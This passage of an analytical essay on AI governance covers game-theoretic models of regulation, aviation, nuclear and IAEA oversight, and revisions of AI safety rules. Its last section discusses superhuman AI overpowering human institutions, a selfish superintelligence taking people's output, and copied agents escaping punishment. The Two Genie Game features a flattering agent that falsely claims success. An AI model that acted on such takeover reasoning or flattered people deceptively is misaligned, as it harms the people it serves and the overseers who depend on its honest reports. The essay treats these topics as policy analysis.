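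The values in the table are invented, but they show how this might look to an outside observer. Developers gain 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.22 by complying, while regulators lose 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7 by enforcing. In the replicator equation, compliance grows at a rate of 0.055 and enforcement shrinks at a rate of 0.168. An observer who tracked only developers would conclude that regulation was working. But if trust stays at 0.8, developers do worse by complying once the share of enforcing regulators drops below about 42%, and compliance then falls too.

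### Users who check the regulator's record

Alalawi and colleagues then let users see each regulator's record. Users now either adopt a system only if its regulator has a good record, or never adopt at all, and *x* is the share who trust on this condition. A lax regulator gets no income from them, so b_R no longer cancels out. The regulators' advantage from enforcing becomes

−c_R + b_R*x* + (b_fo − v)*x*(1 − *y*).

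With the same invented values, this is −0.5 + 3.2 − 0.2 = 2.5, compared with −0.7 before. The developers' formula is unchanged, so they still gain 0.22 by complying, but enforcement now spreads instead of shrinking. If everyone eventually trusts, complies and enforces, nobody has a reason to change. Developers gain u − c_P = 1 by continuing to comply, and regulators gain b_R − c_R = 3.5 by continuing to enforce.

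If half of developers comply, regulators gain by enforcing only when more than about 13% of users are willing to trust a good regulator. If no regulator enforces, these users never adopt anything and earn the same as users who always refuse. A country that starts with neither trust nor enforcement could therefore remain without either.

The replicator equations assume very large populations, so Alalawi and colleagues also simulated 100 users, 100 developers and 100 regulators. Each member occasionally compares its payoff with that of a random peer and is more likely to copy a peer who is doing better. They set this tendency low, so someone who sees a peer earning one unit more copies that peer only about 52.5% of the time. On rare occasions, members also try a new strategy at random.

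When enforcement cost little (c_R = 0.5), conditional trust led to trust, compliance and enforcement whether or not unsafe systems did net harm. It did not produce these results when enforcement cost more than the income it protected (c_R = 5 and b_R = 4). Users could even do worse by trusting conditionally. If unsafe systems still had some value, unconditional trusters gained a little by adopting them, while conditional trusters waited for a good regulator that seldom appeared.

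### Rewards for catching unsafe developers

A government could instead pay regulators for each unsafe developer they catch. Without conditional trust, the regulators' advantage from enforcing is then −c_R + *x*(1 − *y*)(b_fo − v). In the example above, this is positive when the reward exceeds 1.75. But if compliance rises to 90%, few offenders are left to catch, and the reward has to exceed 6.75.

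Some of the simulations produced a cycle. Unsafe developers appeared, so regulators enforced the rules to earn rewards. Developers then complied, which left regulators with nobody to catch, so regulators stopped enforcing and unsafe development returned. With the values that Alalawi and colleagues chose, and with all users trusting, these cycles centre on two-thirds of developers complying and one-third of regulators enforcing. From other starting points, users never developed trust, so regulators had no rewards to earn and developers ignored the rules.

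The paper also lists as stable a state in which users trust and developers comply even though nobody enforces the rules. This state is not stable under the paper's own equations, because any developer in it could save c_P by not complying.

The cycle is a good reason not to pay only for catching violations. A reward for accurate reports, like the one in the Gujarat pollution experiment, is still paid when everyone complies.

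### When checking costs something

Conditional trust works in this game partly because checking a regulator's record takes no effort and is always accurate. Users also cannot choose to trust blindly. If they could, and checking took any effort, blind trusters would do slightly better than careful ones whenever all regulators were good.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models a game in which a user deals with the same developer for several rounds and pays a fee for each check of the developer's conduct. The paper defines trust as checking less often, so a person who stops verifying a chatbot's answers has come to trust it. Regulators are not players in the game, but unsafe developers pay a fixed penalty when users adopt their systems.

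Users can follow any of five strategies. They can always adopt or never adopt, in both cases without checking. They can also check every round and adopt only if the developer was safe in the round before. The last two strategies start the same way. In one, users check only occasionally after several safe rounds in a row. In the other, they stop adopting after several unsafe rounds and check only occasionally.

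The analysis found three simple states that can last.

| Long-run state | When it lasts |
|---|---|
| Nobody adopts, and developers are unsafe | Unsafe systems do users net harm |
| Everyone adopts, and developers are unsafe | Unsafe systems still benefit users, and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety |
| Everyone adopts, and developers are safe | The penalty is larger than the cost of safety |

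If unsafe systems are harmful and the penalty is large, both the first and the last state can persist, so the outcome depends on where a society starts. Strategies that involve checking don't add a better state, but they affect which state the population reaches.

A small share of careful users can be enough to make safety more profitable for developers. In one set of simulations, each adoption was worth 4 to a developer, minus 0.5 if the developer was safe or a 0.1 penalty if it was unsafe, and each relationship with a user could last ten rounds. A safe developer earned 3.5 a round. An unsafe one earned 3.9 a round from users who never checked, but it lost the others after the first round and averaged only 0.39 a round from them. If nobody refuses AI altogether, unsafe development therefore earns more only when more than about 89% of users never check.

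Results depended heavily on how much a check cost users. When checks cost little, all developers became safe, and the most common type of user gave up on unsafe developers. At a cost of 0.5, an eighth of what a safe system was worth to a user, safety and carelessness rose and fell in cycles. At a cost of 1, most users stopped checking, developers took advantage of them, and adoption collapsed.

Bashir and colleagues conclude that a good outcome needs both cheap checking and penalties larger than the cost of safety. But their simulations suggest that cheap checking can sometimes make up for weak penalties, since the penalty in these runs was only a fifth of the cost of safety. The good outcome may be fragile, however, because users who skip the checks save money when every developer is safe. Other users will tend to copy them until developers can again profit from neglecting safety.

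In another version of the model, 100 simulated users and 100 developers learned from their own trial and error, through reinforcement learning, instead of copying others. Safe development survived at higher checking prices than before, because learners kept experimenting and so some users were always checking. When learners experimented 10% of the time, 56% of developers were still safe at a checking price of 2. This suggests that policy may only need to keep a minority of users checking, perhaps large companies that can afford it.

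### Journalists as watchdogs

Most people will never read an audit report, but they may read a newspaper article about one. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds a fourth population, commentators such as journalists, who tell users whether to adopt a system. A commentator can pay to investigate, which always reveals the truth, or guess for free. Users either follow the advice or never adopt a system.

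Commentators have interests of their own. Let c_I be the cost of investigating, b_I the gain in reputation from good advice, c_w the loss from bad advice and p_w the chance that a guess is wrong. If all users follow the advice, investigating pays when

p_w(b_I + c_w) > c_I.

If half of all guesses are wrong and b_I and c_w are both 1, an investigation is worth up to 1. A commentator will therefore investigate if doing so subtracts 0.5 from their payoff, but not if it subtracts 5. An investigation is worth less if fewer users follow the advice.

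The results depend on whom the commentators investigate. If they report accurately on developers, an unsafe developer saves a safety cost of 0.5 but loses the whole sale, worth 4 in the simulations, so developers comply without any regulator. If commentators report on regulators instead, the game works much like the one with conditional trust. Trust, compliance and enforcement can all last if commentators gain on net from investigating, b_R is larger than c_R, and the penalty u is larger than the cost of compliance c_P.

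This seems to favour investigating developers, which requires one fewer institution. But in the game, both kinds of investigation are perfectly accurate. In practice, a journalist can probably find out whether an agency has inspected anyone this year, while specialists with inside access still have difficulty establishing whether a frontier model is safe. Even METR's investigators expected some errors in their account of the Hugging Face attack.

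### Language models as players

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) gave the three-population game to language models. One agent played the user, one the developer and one the regulator, and each received a description of the payoffs. All three ran on the same model, either GPT-4o or Mistral Large, and could not communicate with each other. The game isn't a textbook example like the prisoner's dilemma, so the agents were less likely to repeat answers from their training data.

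In single-round games, conditional trust made GPT-4o agents more trusting and compliant, roughly as the equations predict when enforcement is cheap. It had the opposite effect with Mistral Large, where users tended not to trust, developers not to comply and regulators not to enforce, even when enforcement was cheap.

The models also differed in ten-round games. GPT-4o agents playing developers and regulators mostly cooperated at first, but less as the game went on. Cooperation among Mistral Large agents dipped early and recovered. With both models, most games with conditional trust ended in distrust when Buscemi and colleagues gave one agent a personality, such as a cautious user or a strict regulator.

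The researchers suggest that the agents had absorbed public distrust of AI companies and regulators from their training data, but they didn't test this. Both models are now old, and newer ones might play differently. The experiment is relevant mainly to companies that let agents help decide how to respond to regulation, because the same incentive could push two vendors' agents in opposite directions. It doesn't confirm or refute a forecast about people.

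### The Two Genie Game

The games described so far model whether developers will build safe systems. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models whether users will choose a safer agent over a more flattering one, and whether they will be better off if they do. The game is set in a village with two genies. The first always claims to have granted a wish and does whatever leaves the villager feeling satisfied. It represents an extreme form of an agent trained on human approval. The second scores each possible action, including refusal, by the harm it might do, and chooses the action with the lowest score. It may therefore refuse a wish or propose a different one.

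The paper calls this scoring an audit. The agent audits itself, and no outside auditor checks the result. The other safeguard is the village's shared memory of harm.

The results rest on nine assumptions. Five concern the village:

- Villagers can eventually tell when a wish was not really granted.
- They tell one another what happened.
- Their shared record of harm grows and never shrinks.
- What each villager hears reflects how many people in the whole village use each genie.
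- The village's resources run down and never recover.

The other four are more technical. The audit's priorities must overlap with the villagers' values, and the harm it prevents must be close enough to what they care about. Random events must not bias what villagers learn on average, and villagers must form their impressions faster than they switch genies.

Under these assumptions, and for suitable patterns in how readily villagers respond to shared experience, the village has a tipping point *X**. If more than this share of villagers use the careful genie, the rest will very probably follow. Otherwise, the village tends to drift back to the flattering genie.

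The careful genie also needs a village of the right size. The village must have more than 1/(½ − *X**) members, so a tipping point of 40% requires more than ten. Its size also has an upper limit, because adoption starts with a few chance trials, and chance is less likely to carry a large village past the tipping point before its resources run out. This limit grows only with the logarithm of the resources, so squaring the resources roughly doubles it. Size here means the number of independent sources of experience rather than the number of people, so a million users who repeat the same few posts may count as a small village.

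The paper's most useful result is that the careful genie can win while making the village worse off. In an invented example, villagers care equally about deceit and greed, but the audit measures only deceit. The careful genie reduces the harm from deceit by 2 and increases the harm from greed by 5. The audit records an improvement of 2, but by their own values the villagers are worse off by 3. Lewis-Sandy finds that such a genie can take over only if it is substantially more useful to each individual than its rival, because otherwise it would fail to attract users.

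Nothing in the game corrects this mistake later. Villagers switched because they could compare the two genies, and once everyone has switched, they can no longer do so. Even an audit based on the villagers' values can make harm permanent if the harm appears only after everyone has switched to the careful genie.

Proof-checking software confirmed much of the algebra, but it can't confirm that people share experiences or change their minds as the equations require, and the paper includes no measurements of either. Its warning about audits depends less on these assumptions, since any scoring system that leaves out a serious harm can certify a harmful product.

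### Unmeasured values

Alalawi and colleagues chose their numbers to explore different possibilities rather than estimating them from real companies or agencies. Their good outcome depends on b_R being larger than c_R, and it isn't obvious that this holds anywhere. They assume that a regulator's income rises when people adopt AI, but many public agencies get their budget from the legislature, and it may not change when users lose confidence. If b_R is zero in the example above, the regulators' advantage returns to −0.7 and discerning users have no effect.

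The units are also arbitrary, so the equations don't indicate whether enforcement would decay over two years or twenty. Using real dollar amounts can still be informative. The maximum fine for a first violation of the Illinois audit law is $1 million. If that were a developer's only possible loss, and *x* and *z* were 0.8 and 0.6, complying would save money only if it cost less than $480,000. A large developer might also fear lawsuits and lost customers, but nobody has measured those losses in a way that would give a value for *u*.

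Some conclusions need less measurement. In the basic game, enforcement decays whenever it costs the regulator something and brings nothing in return. But this also assumes that regulators care only about payoffs, and inspectors may take pride in their work or fear disgrace, as in Ostrom's account of norms. If a regulator valued doing the job properly at more than 0.7, the result in the example would reverse.

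Four of the five papers share a corresponding author, The Anh Han of Teesside University, and use closely related equations. Their agreement that enforcement needs its own incentives is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be.

### Fixed rules, unequal power and lasting harm

These games about how governance evolves mostly model changes in behaviour under fixed rules. Developers can choose whether to comply, but no player can propose a new kind of licence or abolish the regulator. In Ostrom's terms, the games include operational rules but not the rules for changing them. California's SB 813 lost its main legal incentive and its proposed commission before it became law. Representing that in these games would require replacing the payoffs partway through.

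Developers in the games also have no influence over the penalty. Suppose one could lobby to reduce u from 1.5 to 0.5. In the worked example, complying costs 0.5, while cutting corners brings an average penalty of 0.72. Successful lobbying would lower that average to 0.24, so lobbying and cutting corners would be cheaper than complying if the lobbying cost less than 0.26. The lower penalty would also save the developer's competitors money, so a company with a large share of the market has the most reason to pay for lobbying.

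Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and they differ greatly in size. The replicator equations instead describe countless developers of equal weight, none of which affects the total on its own. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that their game also leaves out much of the race between AI companies, and that it doesn't let users choose among systems or developers move to countries with weaker rules. They suggest treating each group of countries as an island that competes with others for developers and copies successful rules.

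The three-population game also leaves out harm to bystanders. It counts only the user's own gain or loss, so a system that helps its user commit fraud would look like a good product. Discerning users can't be expected to discipline a developer whose product harms somebody else.

A more serious omission in most of these games is irreversible harm. An unsafe system reduces one user's payoff, and the next encounter starts afresh. Enforcement punishes the developer but doesn't undo the user's loss. This suits consumer products better than disasters that people can't recover from. If enforcement alternated between strict and lax, and each lax phase brought a 5% chance of catastrophe, ten cycles would bring about a 40% chance, even if the average outcome looked acceptable. The Two Genie Game is a partial exception because its record of harm never shrinks and its resources run out, though it has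 no regulators who could intervene.

### Data that would test the forecasts

Alalawi and colleagues call for real-world tests of their predictions. The most direct test would follow a group of regulators or auditors for several years and record what they spend on inspections, how many breaches they find and what they earn. If they are rewarded for finding breaches, inspections should fall after compliance rises, and breaches should increase some time later. Inspection records from food safety or pollution control could allow an earlier test than records from AI, where most auditing requirements haven't started.

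Testing conditional trust requires knowing whether customers react when a regulator's reputation changes. California's new system may provide cases from 2028, if the state suspends an independent verification organization that several developers have used. Researchers could compare those developers' sales with sales at similar companies whose verification organization remained in good standing. They should also check whether the suspended organization lost income, because the theory requires regulators to be worse off when users leave.

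To measure the effect of checking costs, researchers could give a random half of a group of business customers free, standardized test results for the AI products they use, and leave the rest to do their own checking. Bashir and colleagues' game predicts that the first half will check more often and drop unsafe products sooner. To find out whether developers respond, the researchers would have to vary the share of customers who get the results across separate markets, since one developer usually serves both groups.

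For the Two Genie Game, researchers could survey users about which harms matter most and compare the answers with the weights in an agent's scoring system. They would also need records of when users switch agents and what they had heard before switching. To detect harm that appears years later, researchers would have to keep tracking after one agent has taken over the market.

Any of these studies would be more convincing if the researchers published their estimates and forecasts before collecting the results. With this many adjustable values, someone can usually find a set that fits the results afterwards. The forecasts should also beat a simple rule, such as predicting that next year's compliance rate will equal this year's.

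## How safety rules are revised after failures

In the evolutionary games, the rules mostly stay fixed while people change their behaviour. In practice, legislatures, regulators and companies also rewrite the rules, often after an accident. Aviation and nuclear power have decades of experience with this and AI has little, although in 2026 Anthropic and the European Union both made large changes to rules they had adopted two or three years earlier.

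### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them while they can still change the technology, which is rarely the case. Early on, engineers can change a design cheaply, but nobody knows which effects to guard against. The effects become clear only after many people have adopted the technology. By then, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, it has attracted groups with an interest in its continued use.

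Safety requirements can be harder to add once a protocol is widely used. A small example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which authorization is optional. Requiring it when Anthropic released the protocol in 2024 would have inconvenienced almost nobody, but requiring it now would make thousands of servers noncompliant.

Late changes are difficult but possible. Carmakers added seat belts and catalytic converters long after people had come to depend on cars. Collingridge recommended favouring decisions that people can correct cheaply if they prove wrong.

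### Planning to revise a rule

Under adaptive regulation, whoever writes a rule also plans how to revise it. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) sets two conditions. The authority must commit in advance to reconsidering the rule from scratch, and someone must gather new evidence for that review.

US air pollution standards are an example of rules with a built-in process for revision. In 1977, Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to reconsider each standard every five years. The reviews use health research, including a ten-year programme on airborne particles that Congress funded with the reviews in mind. The EPA can amend a standard without a new act of Congress. Outside scientists check the summary of the evidence before policy officials decide how to respond, to guard against standards being weakened unnoticed.

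The standards have no expiry date, so they stayed in force even though the EPA often missed its review deadlines and began several reviews only after lawsuits. If the standards had lapsed, polluters could have escaped them just by delaying the review. Expiry dates are better suited to exemptions and emergency measures, which should end unless someone acts to renew them.

The reviews changed what the EPA regulates as well as how strictly. Its early particle standard targeted visible smoke. After studies linked illness most strongly to small particles, the EPA limited those under 10 micrometres across, and later those under 2.5. Across the programme, some reviews tightened standards and others relaxed them.

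Few rules work this way. McCray and colleagues examined 32 US efforts to revisit existing rules and found only five that met their conditions. In six of the rejected cases, they could not confirm that promised regular reviews had taken place. In all five that qualified, the people who assessed the evidence worked separately from those who could change the rule.

The Regulatory Review's *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (2021) suggests that repeated reviews would produce more learning than a single one. But the same publication's *Regulatory Trial and Error* (2019) points out that companies need some stability to plan. A developer has little reason to spend $50 million to meet a rule that may be gone in a year. McCray and colleagues suggest saving planned adaptation for cases where the facts are very uncertain or the stakes are very high, and AI meets both conditions.

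### Confidential reports in aviation

On December 1, 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

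The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a safety reporting programme in 1975, but most aviation groups opposed it. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, attributes this to distrust. The FAA could punish the people it was asking to report their own mistakes, and many of them believed that it had manipulated or left out data in an earlier study of near-collisions. In 1976, the FAA therefore brought in NASA, which can't discipline pilots, to run the system as an "honest broker".

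A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a form with their name on a detachable strip. NASA first checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. The system doesn't protect those reports, so NASA passes them to the authorities with the name attached. For any other report, an analyst may phone the person for more details, then returns the strip as proof of filing and removes anything else that could identify them. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA alerts an organization that can fix it.

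Reporters also get some protection from punishment. At first, the FAA waived penalties for everyone involved in a reported incident. Its head, Langhorne Bond, tried to end the waiver in 1979. He said it had blocked 116 actions against airline pilots over two years, while the FAA completed 324. He also complained that one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Aviation groups feared that people would stop reporting without the waiver. A congressman replied to Bond that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA didn't check with NASA within 45 days.

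The two sides compromised, and the waiver now covers only the person who files the report. The FAA can still record a violation by that person, but it imposes no fine or suspension. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists further conditions, including filing within ten days and having no violation on record from the previous five years.

The system's designers expected 2,000 reports a year and soon received more than 5,000. NASA now generally gets over 10,000 a month and has issued more than 8,150 alerts. One early alert led an airport to resurface a runway that was dangerously slick in the rain. This is good evidence that warnings reach people who can act on them, but NASA says it is impossible to know how many accidents the system has prevented. Bond's regional directors claimed they had learned nothing significant from the reports, although they had an interest in defending the FAA's own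 data.

### Peer inspection in nuclear power

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission called for strict government standards and also told the industry to police its own standards of excellence. That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies and gave the fullest account of how it works.

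INPO inspected each nuclear site every two years. A team of about 20 spent two weeks at the plant and assessed everything from maintenance to safety culture. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on long loan from the industry, and a third came from other utilities for that inspection only. The inspectors from other utilities did not work for the company under inspection, unlike the Boeing employees who helped certify the 737 MAX.

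INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and read out every grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 meant a shutdown. The industry's mutual insurer could also see the grades, and charged less for plants with better grades. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) adds that a utility that ignored INPO could lose its membership, which would make insurance hard to get, though INPO had never needed to revoke a membership.

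INPO showed its influence at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. Its inspectors had reported serious problems there from 1984, including staff asleep on the job. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, eventually ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then criticized the owner's recovery plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

The utilities accepted this scrutiny because a second serious accident at any plant would have threatened all of them. They also controlled INPO's board, and INPO kept individual grades from the public.

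According to INPO, a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63% of its maximum possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median plant produced over 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from NEI, the industry's trade body, credits the utilities' own safety culture and a strong independent regulator as well as INPO.

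Some critics doubt that the improvement was so large. Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) objects that some high-priority safety issues had stayed open for nearly 20 years. In 2002, after about two decades of INPO inspections, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the reactor's steel lid. INPO blamed shortfalls in safety culture, which its inspections are supposed to detect.

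### Nuclear inspections after Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't use civilian nuclear material to make them. Until 1991, its inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared. After the Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the UN Security Council discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a complex that the IAEA regularly inspected.

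In 1997, the IAEA's board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. A country that adopts it must declare much more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium.

Governments accepted the protocol partly because each wanted assurance that its rivals weren't hiding a weapons programme. Joining was also voluntary. The five recognized nuclear powers adopted their own versions, with broad exceptions, which partly answered the complaint that only other countries bore the burden.

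About 140 countries now have the protocol in force. In 2003, one of the new methods, swab sampling, revealed traces of highly enriched uranium in Iran and helped inspectors uncover undeclared work. But Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021, and the agency lost access it badly needed there. As with aviation reports, nobody can count the programmes that inspections deterred.

### Which lessons carry over to AI

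Whether these methods would work for AI depends on how closely its conditions resemble those in which they succeeded.

| | Aviation reporting | INPO | IAEA inspections | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Many reporters, one national regulator | 26 utilities in 2011 | Most of the world's countries | Few leading developers, many companies that adapt or use their models |
| Visible materials | Aircraft and flight records | Reactors at fixed sites | Uranium, which leaves traces | Chips and data centres, but not what runs on them |
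| Speed of change | Aircraft designs last decades | Reactors last decades | Enrichment plants take years to build | New models several times a year |
| Shared interest in avoiding accidents | Strong | Very strong | Mixed, because some states want weapons | Mixed, because developers are racing |
| Ease of copying | Low | Low | Low, because material is scarce | High once someone has a model's files |

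Confidential reporting applies best to AI because it doesn't depend on visible materials or agreement among rival countries. AI has already had something like the near miss before the TWA crash. With a reporting system, other developers could have learned about the message board that a team at OpenAI noticed about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, although OpenAI failed to act on its own warnings.

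The aviation model would need changes to work for AI. A pilot mainly fears the regulator, but an engineer at an AI company may fear being fired, so a waiver of government penalties would not be enough. Anonymity would also be harder to preserve. NASA agreed to remove airline names and aircraft models from its data, but readers could easily guess which of a handful of AI companies had lost control of 1,200 agents.

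California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to tell an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymized summary each year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. Because companies face penalties for not reporting, these laws should capture some serious events that a company would prefer to hide. But California's definition concentrates on deaths, injuries and dangerous loss of control, whereas most aviation reports concern events in which nobody was hurt.

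INPO's methods only partly suit AI. The few leading developers could inspect one another, and a disaster at one might bring strict regulation for all. But an inspection every two years would miss several generations of models. The oil-spill commission also had doubts about copying INPO in an industry with changing technology and trade secrets, both of which AI also has. Anthropic already withholds its models' architecture from METR for fear of leaks.

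The commission also warned against putting a safety institute under the American Petroleum Institute, because that group lobbies for the industry. Oil companies placed their Center for Offshore Safety there anyway. AI companies creating a similar institute would also be tempted to put it under their own lobbying group.

INPO's pressure worked because utilities needed insurance and a regulator backed INPO. AI developers can train models without either. The commission suggested that the government could require oil companies to join a safety institute before they drilled in public waters. The closest equivalent for AI might be to make membership a condition of government contracts or of permits for large data centres. Without such a condition, peer inspection could resemble the voluntary programme under which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let investment banks assess their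 own risks, starting in 2004. The SEC's chairman ended the programme during the 2008 financial crisis and called it "fundamentally flawed".

IAEA inspections are the hardest to reproduce for AI. Inspectors might count chips or measure a data centre's electricity use, but neither would reveal whether its owner was training a dangerous model or serving an ordinary chatbot. Someone can also copy a finished model to another country without moving any material an inspector could test. Inspections would be most useful before training, while a developer still needs a large and visible concentration of chips.

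International work on AI is at a much earlier stage. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel to summarize the evidence on AI each year, and a global dialogue where governments can discuss it. Neither can inspect a developer or change a rule. McCray and colleagues use the phrase "learning without changing" for similar US programmes, such as one that studied the effects of road-safety rules with no apparent attempt to adjust them. Singapore's proposed convention could supply the missing authority, but countries would first have to negotiate and ratify it.

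### Anthropic's policy and the EU's delay

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, ties the safeguards on a model to how dangerous its abilities are. Anthropic originally pledged to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate, but it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

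Defenders of the change can argue that a pause by one company achieves little if its rivals continue, and that a promise the company can't sustain falsely reassures the public. In an earlier version, Anthropic had already warned that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without them. Critics can reply that the pledge was valuable because keeping it would require a sacrifice, and that Anthropic dropped it as competition made that sacrifice larger. In Ostrom's terms, the pledge was a norm, since no outsider could penalize Anthropic for breaking or removing it.

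The EU's AI Act was due to impose duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2, 2026. An amending law that took effect six days before that date postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and December 2, 2027, for other high-risk systems. The law also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

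The main argument for the delay was that technical standards, which would help companies show they were complying, weren't ready. Enforcing vague duties could have punished careful companies for guessing wrong. But the delay leaves job applicants without the planned protections for another 16 months. It may also set a bad precedent, because companies' engineers help write the standards and have less reason to hurry if late standards postpone the law.

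### Telling learning from erosion

McCray and colleagues also found cases of "changing without learning", in which an agency changed or dropped a rule without seeking new evidence of its effects. Both AI revisions responded to evidence that the original rule was hard to carry out, and neither rested mainly on evidence that the danger was smaller than expected. That is a kind of learning, but it is a reason to find a more workable way to provide the same protection. A revision that only removes protection is better explained by erosion.

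Who judged the evidence also matters. Anthropic wrote its policy, decided that part of it was unworkable and approved the replacement. In the EU, elected legislators made the change after a public debate, although companies lobbied them. The EPA separates the assessment of evidence from the decision more than either of them does. Anthropic could come closer to that separation by asking METR to publish its own view of any proposed change before the company adopts it.

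Both revisions were at least public, but safety rules can also weaken in practice without any change to the text. After the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill in 1989, oil companies promised to fund research on cleaning up spills, and the oil-spill commission found that they forgot these commitments as memories faded. For Anthropic, the equivalent would be risk reports that arrive later and contain less each year. A public record of past versions, like the logs that expose false website certificates, would reveal deleted promises, but to find neglected ones, someone has to compare what the company does with what it promised.

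The direction of several revisions is more informative than any single one, because a regulator that follows the evidence should sometimes tighten a rule. The EU's delay faces a clear test in December 2027. If the standards are ready by then, the case for the delay will look much stronger if the duties begin, but the original explanation will no longer fit if lawmakers postpone them again. Anthropic's policy has no such date, and its test will come when the company identifies a danger in a risk report that it can't yet control and a competitor is close behind.

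## Whether institutions can hold against highly capable AI

Critics of the institutional approach doubt that rules would hold if AI systems became far more capable than the people and software enforcing them. The inspectors who graded nuclear plants for INPO, by contrast, were about as capable as the managers they inspected.

### The balance of power

Human institutions work partly because no member can overpower all the others. A rich company can delay a court case but can't defeat the police, and a general who wants to seize power needs soldiers who will obey. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an article on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that superhuman AI would end this balance. The website accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt the development of such systems.

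The article describes an imaginary city whose laws put mice in charge. The mice own most of the property and make decisions by running across a board marked with options, and people must obey those decisions. The mice would predictably lose power, though nobody could say when or what would replace the arrangement.

Advanced AI systems might still need rules among themselves, and an AI that stole from people might then look untrustworthy to other AIs. If Anyone Builds It replies that nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking eggs from his hens. AI systems might also inspect one another's minds to confirm their honesty, or jointly build a successor they all trust. People couldn't take part in such deals because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from a fraudulent one. This is speculative, since no one can yet confirm a model's aims by inspecting it, and the argument assumes that AI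 systems will solve this problem for one another but not for people.

Thompson (2025) uses economics to argue that even a selfish superintelligence would often stop short of taking everything. If people could flee to a rival system, competition would restrain it. A monopolist would benefit from keeping people productive, like a dictator who lives off taxes. Even a system with no long-term stake in people could gain by trading with them instead of stealing, because they could withhold future output if it stole from them.

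The monopolist case depends on the AI gaining more by taking a share of people's output than by using their resources itself. In an invented example, people produce 100 units when the AI takes nothing, and their output falls in proportion to the share *t* that it takes. The AI collects 100*t*(1 − *t*), which peaks at 25 units when *t* is one half and falls to zero when it takes everything. If it could produce 30 units by using people's land and energy itself, it would do better without them. Even if it gained more by letting people produce, they would keep only 25 units, down from 100 when it took nothing.

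The same condition limits an argument from trade. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers and which has a limited supply of chips. Any chip it uses to run a robot can't be used to find primes, so it might pay people to do the robot's work even if the robot would do it better. Trading can therefore be better for the AI than doing all the work itself. Whether trading is also better than seizing what people own depends on how well people can resist and how much their resources are worth to the AI.

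### Punishing an agent that can be copied

A fine deters an agent only if the loss falls on whoever decides whether to break the rule. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change what Betty does, so the law must punish Betty alone. If instead each twin is happy as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can continue, and the law must punish both.

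Those enforcing the law would have to know which AI systems share goals, because suspending one of 1,000 copies of an agent that work towards the same goal removes only about a thousandth of their combined capacity. Human offenders can't easily escape punishment by changing their bodies or social relationships, an obstacle that *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) calls "identity friction". AI agents largely lack this friction, and those without property also have little to lose from punishment.

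Törnberg would hold the agents' operators responsible instead. Arbel and colleagues agree that the law must connect each agent's actions to a person, which they call thin identity, but don't think this is enough. The owner may be bankrupt or abroad, or may have taken reasonable care but been unable to predict what the agent would do. When an employee commits a violent crime, the law can punish the employee as well as a negligent employer. Punishing an AI agent as well as its owner requires thick identity, a way to separate agents into lasting units with coherent goals.

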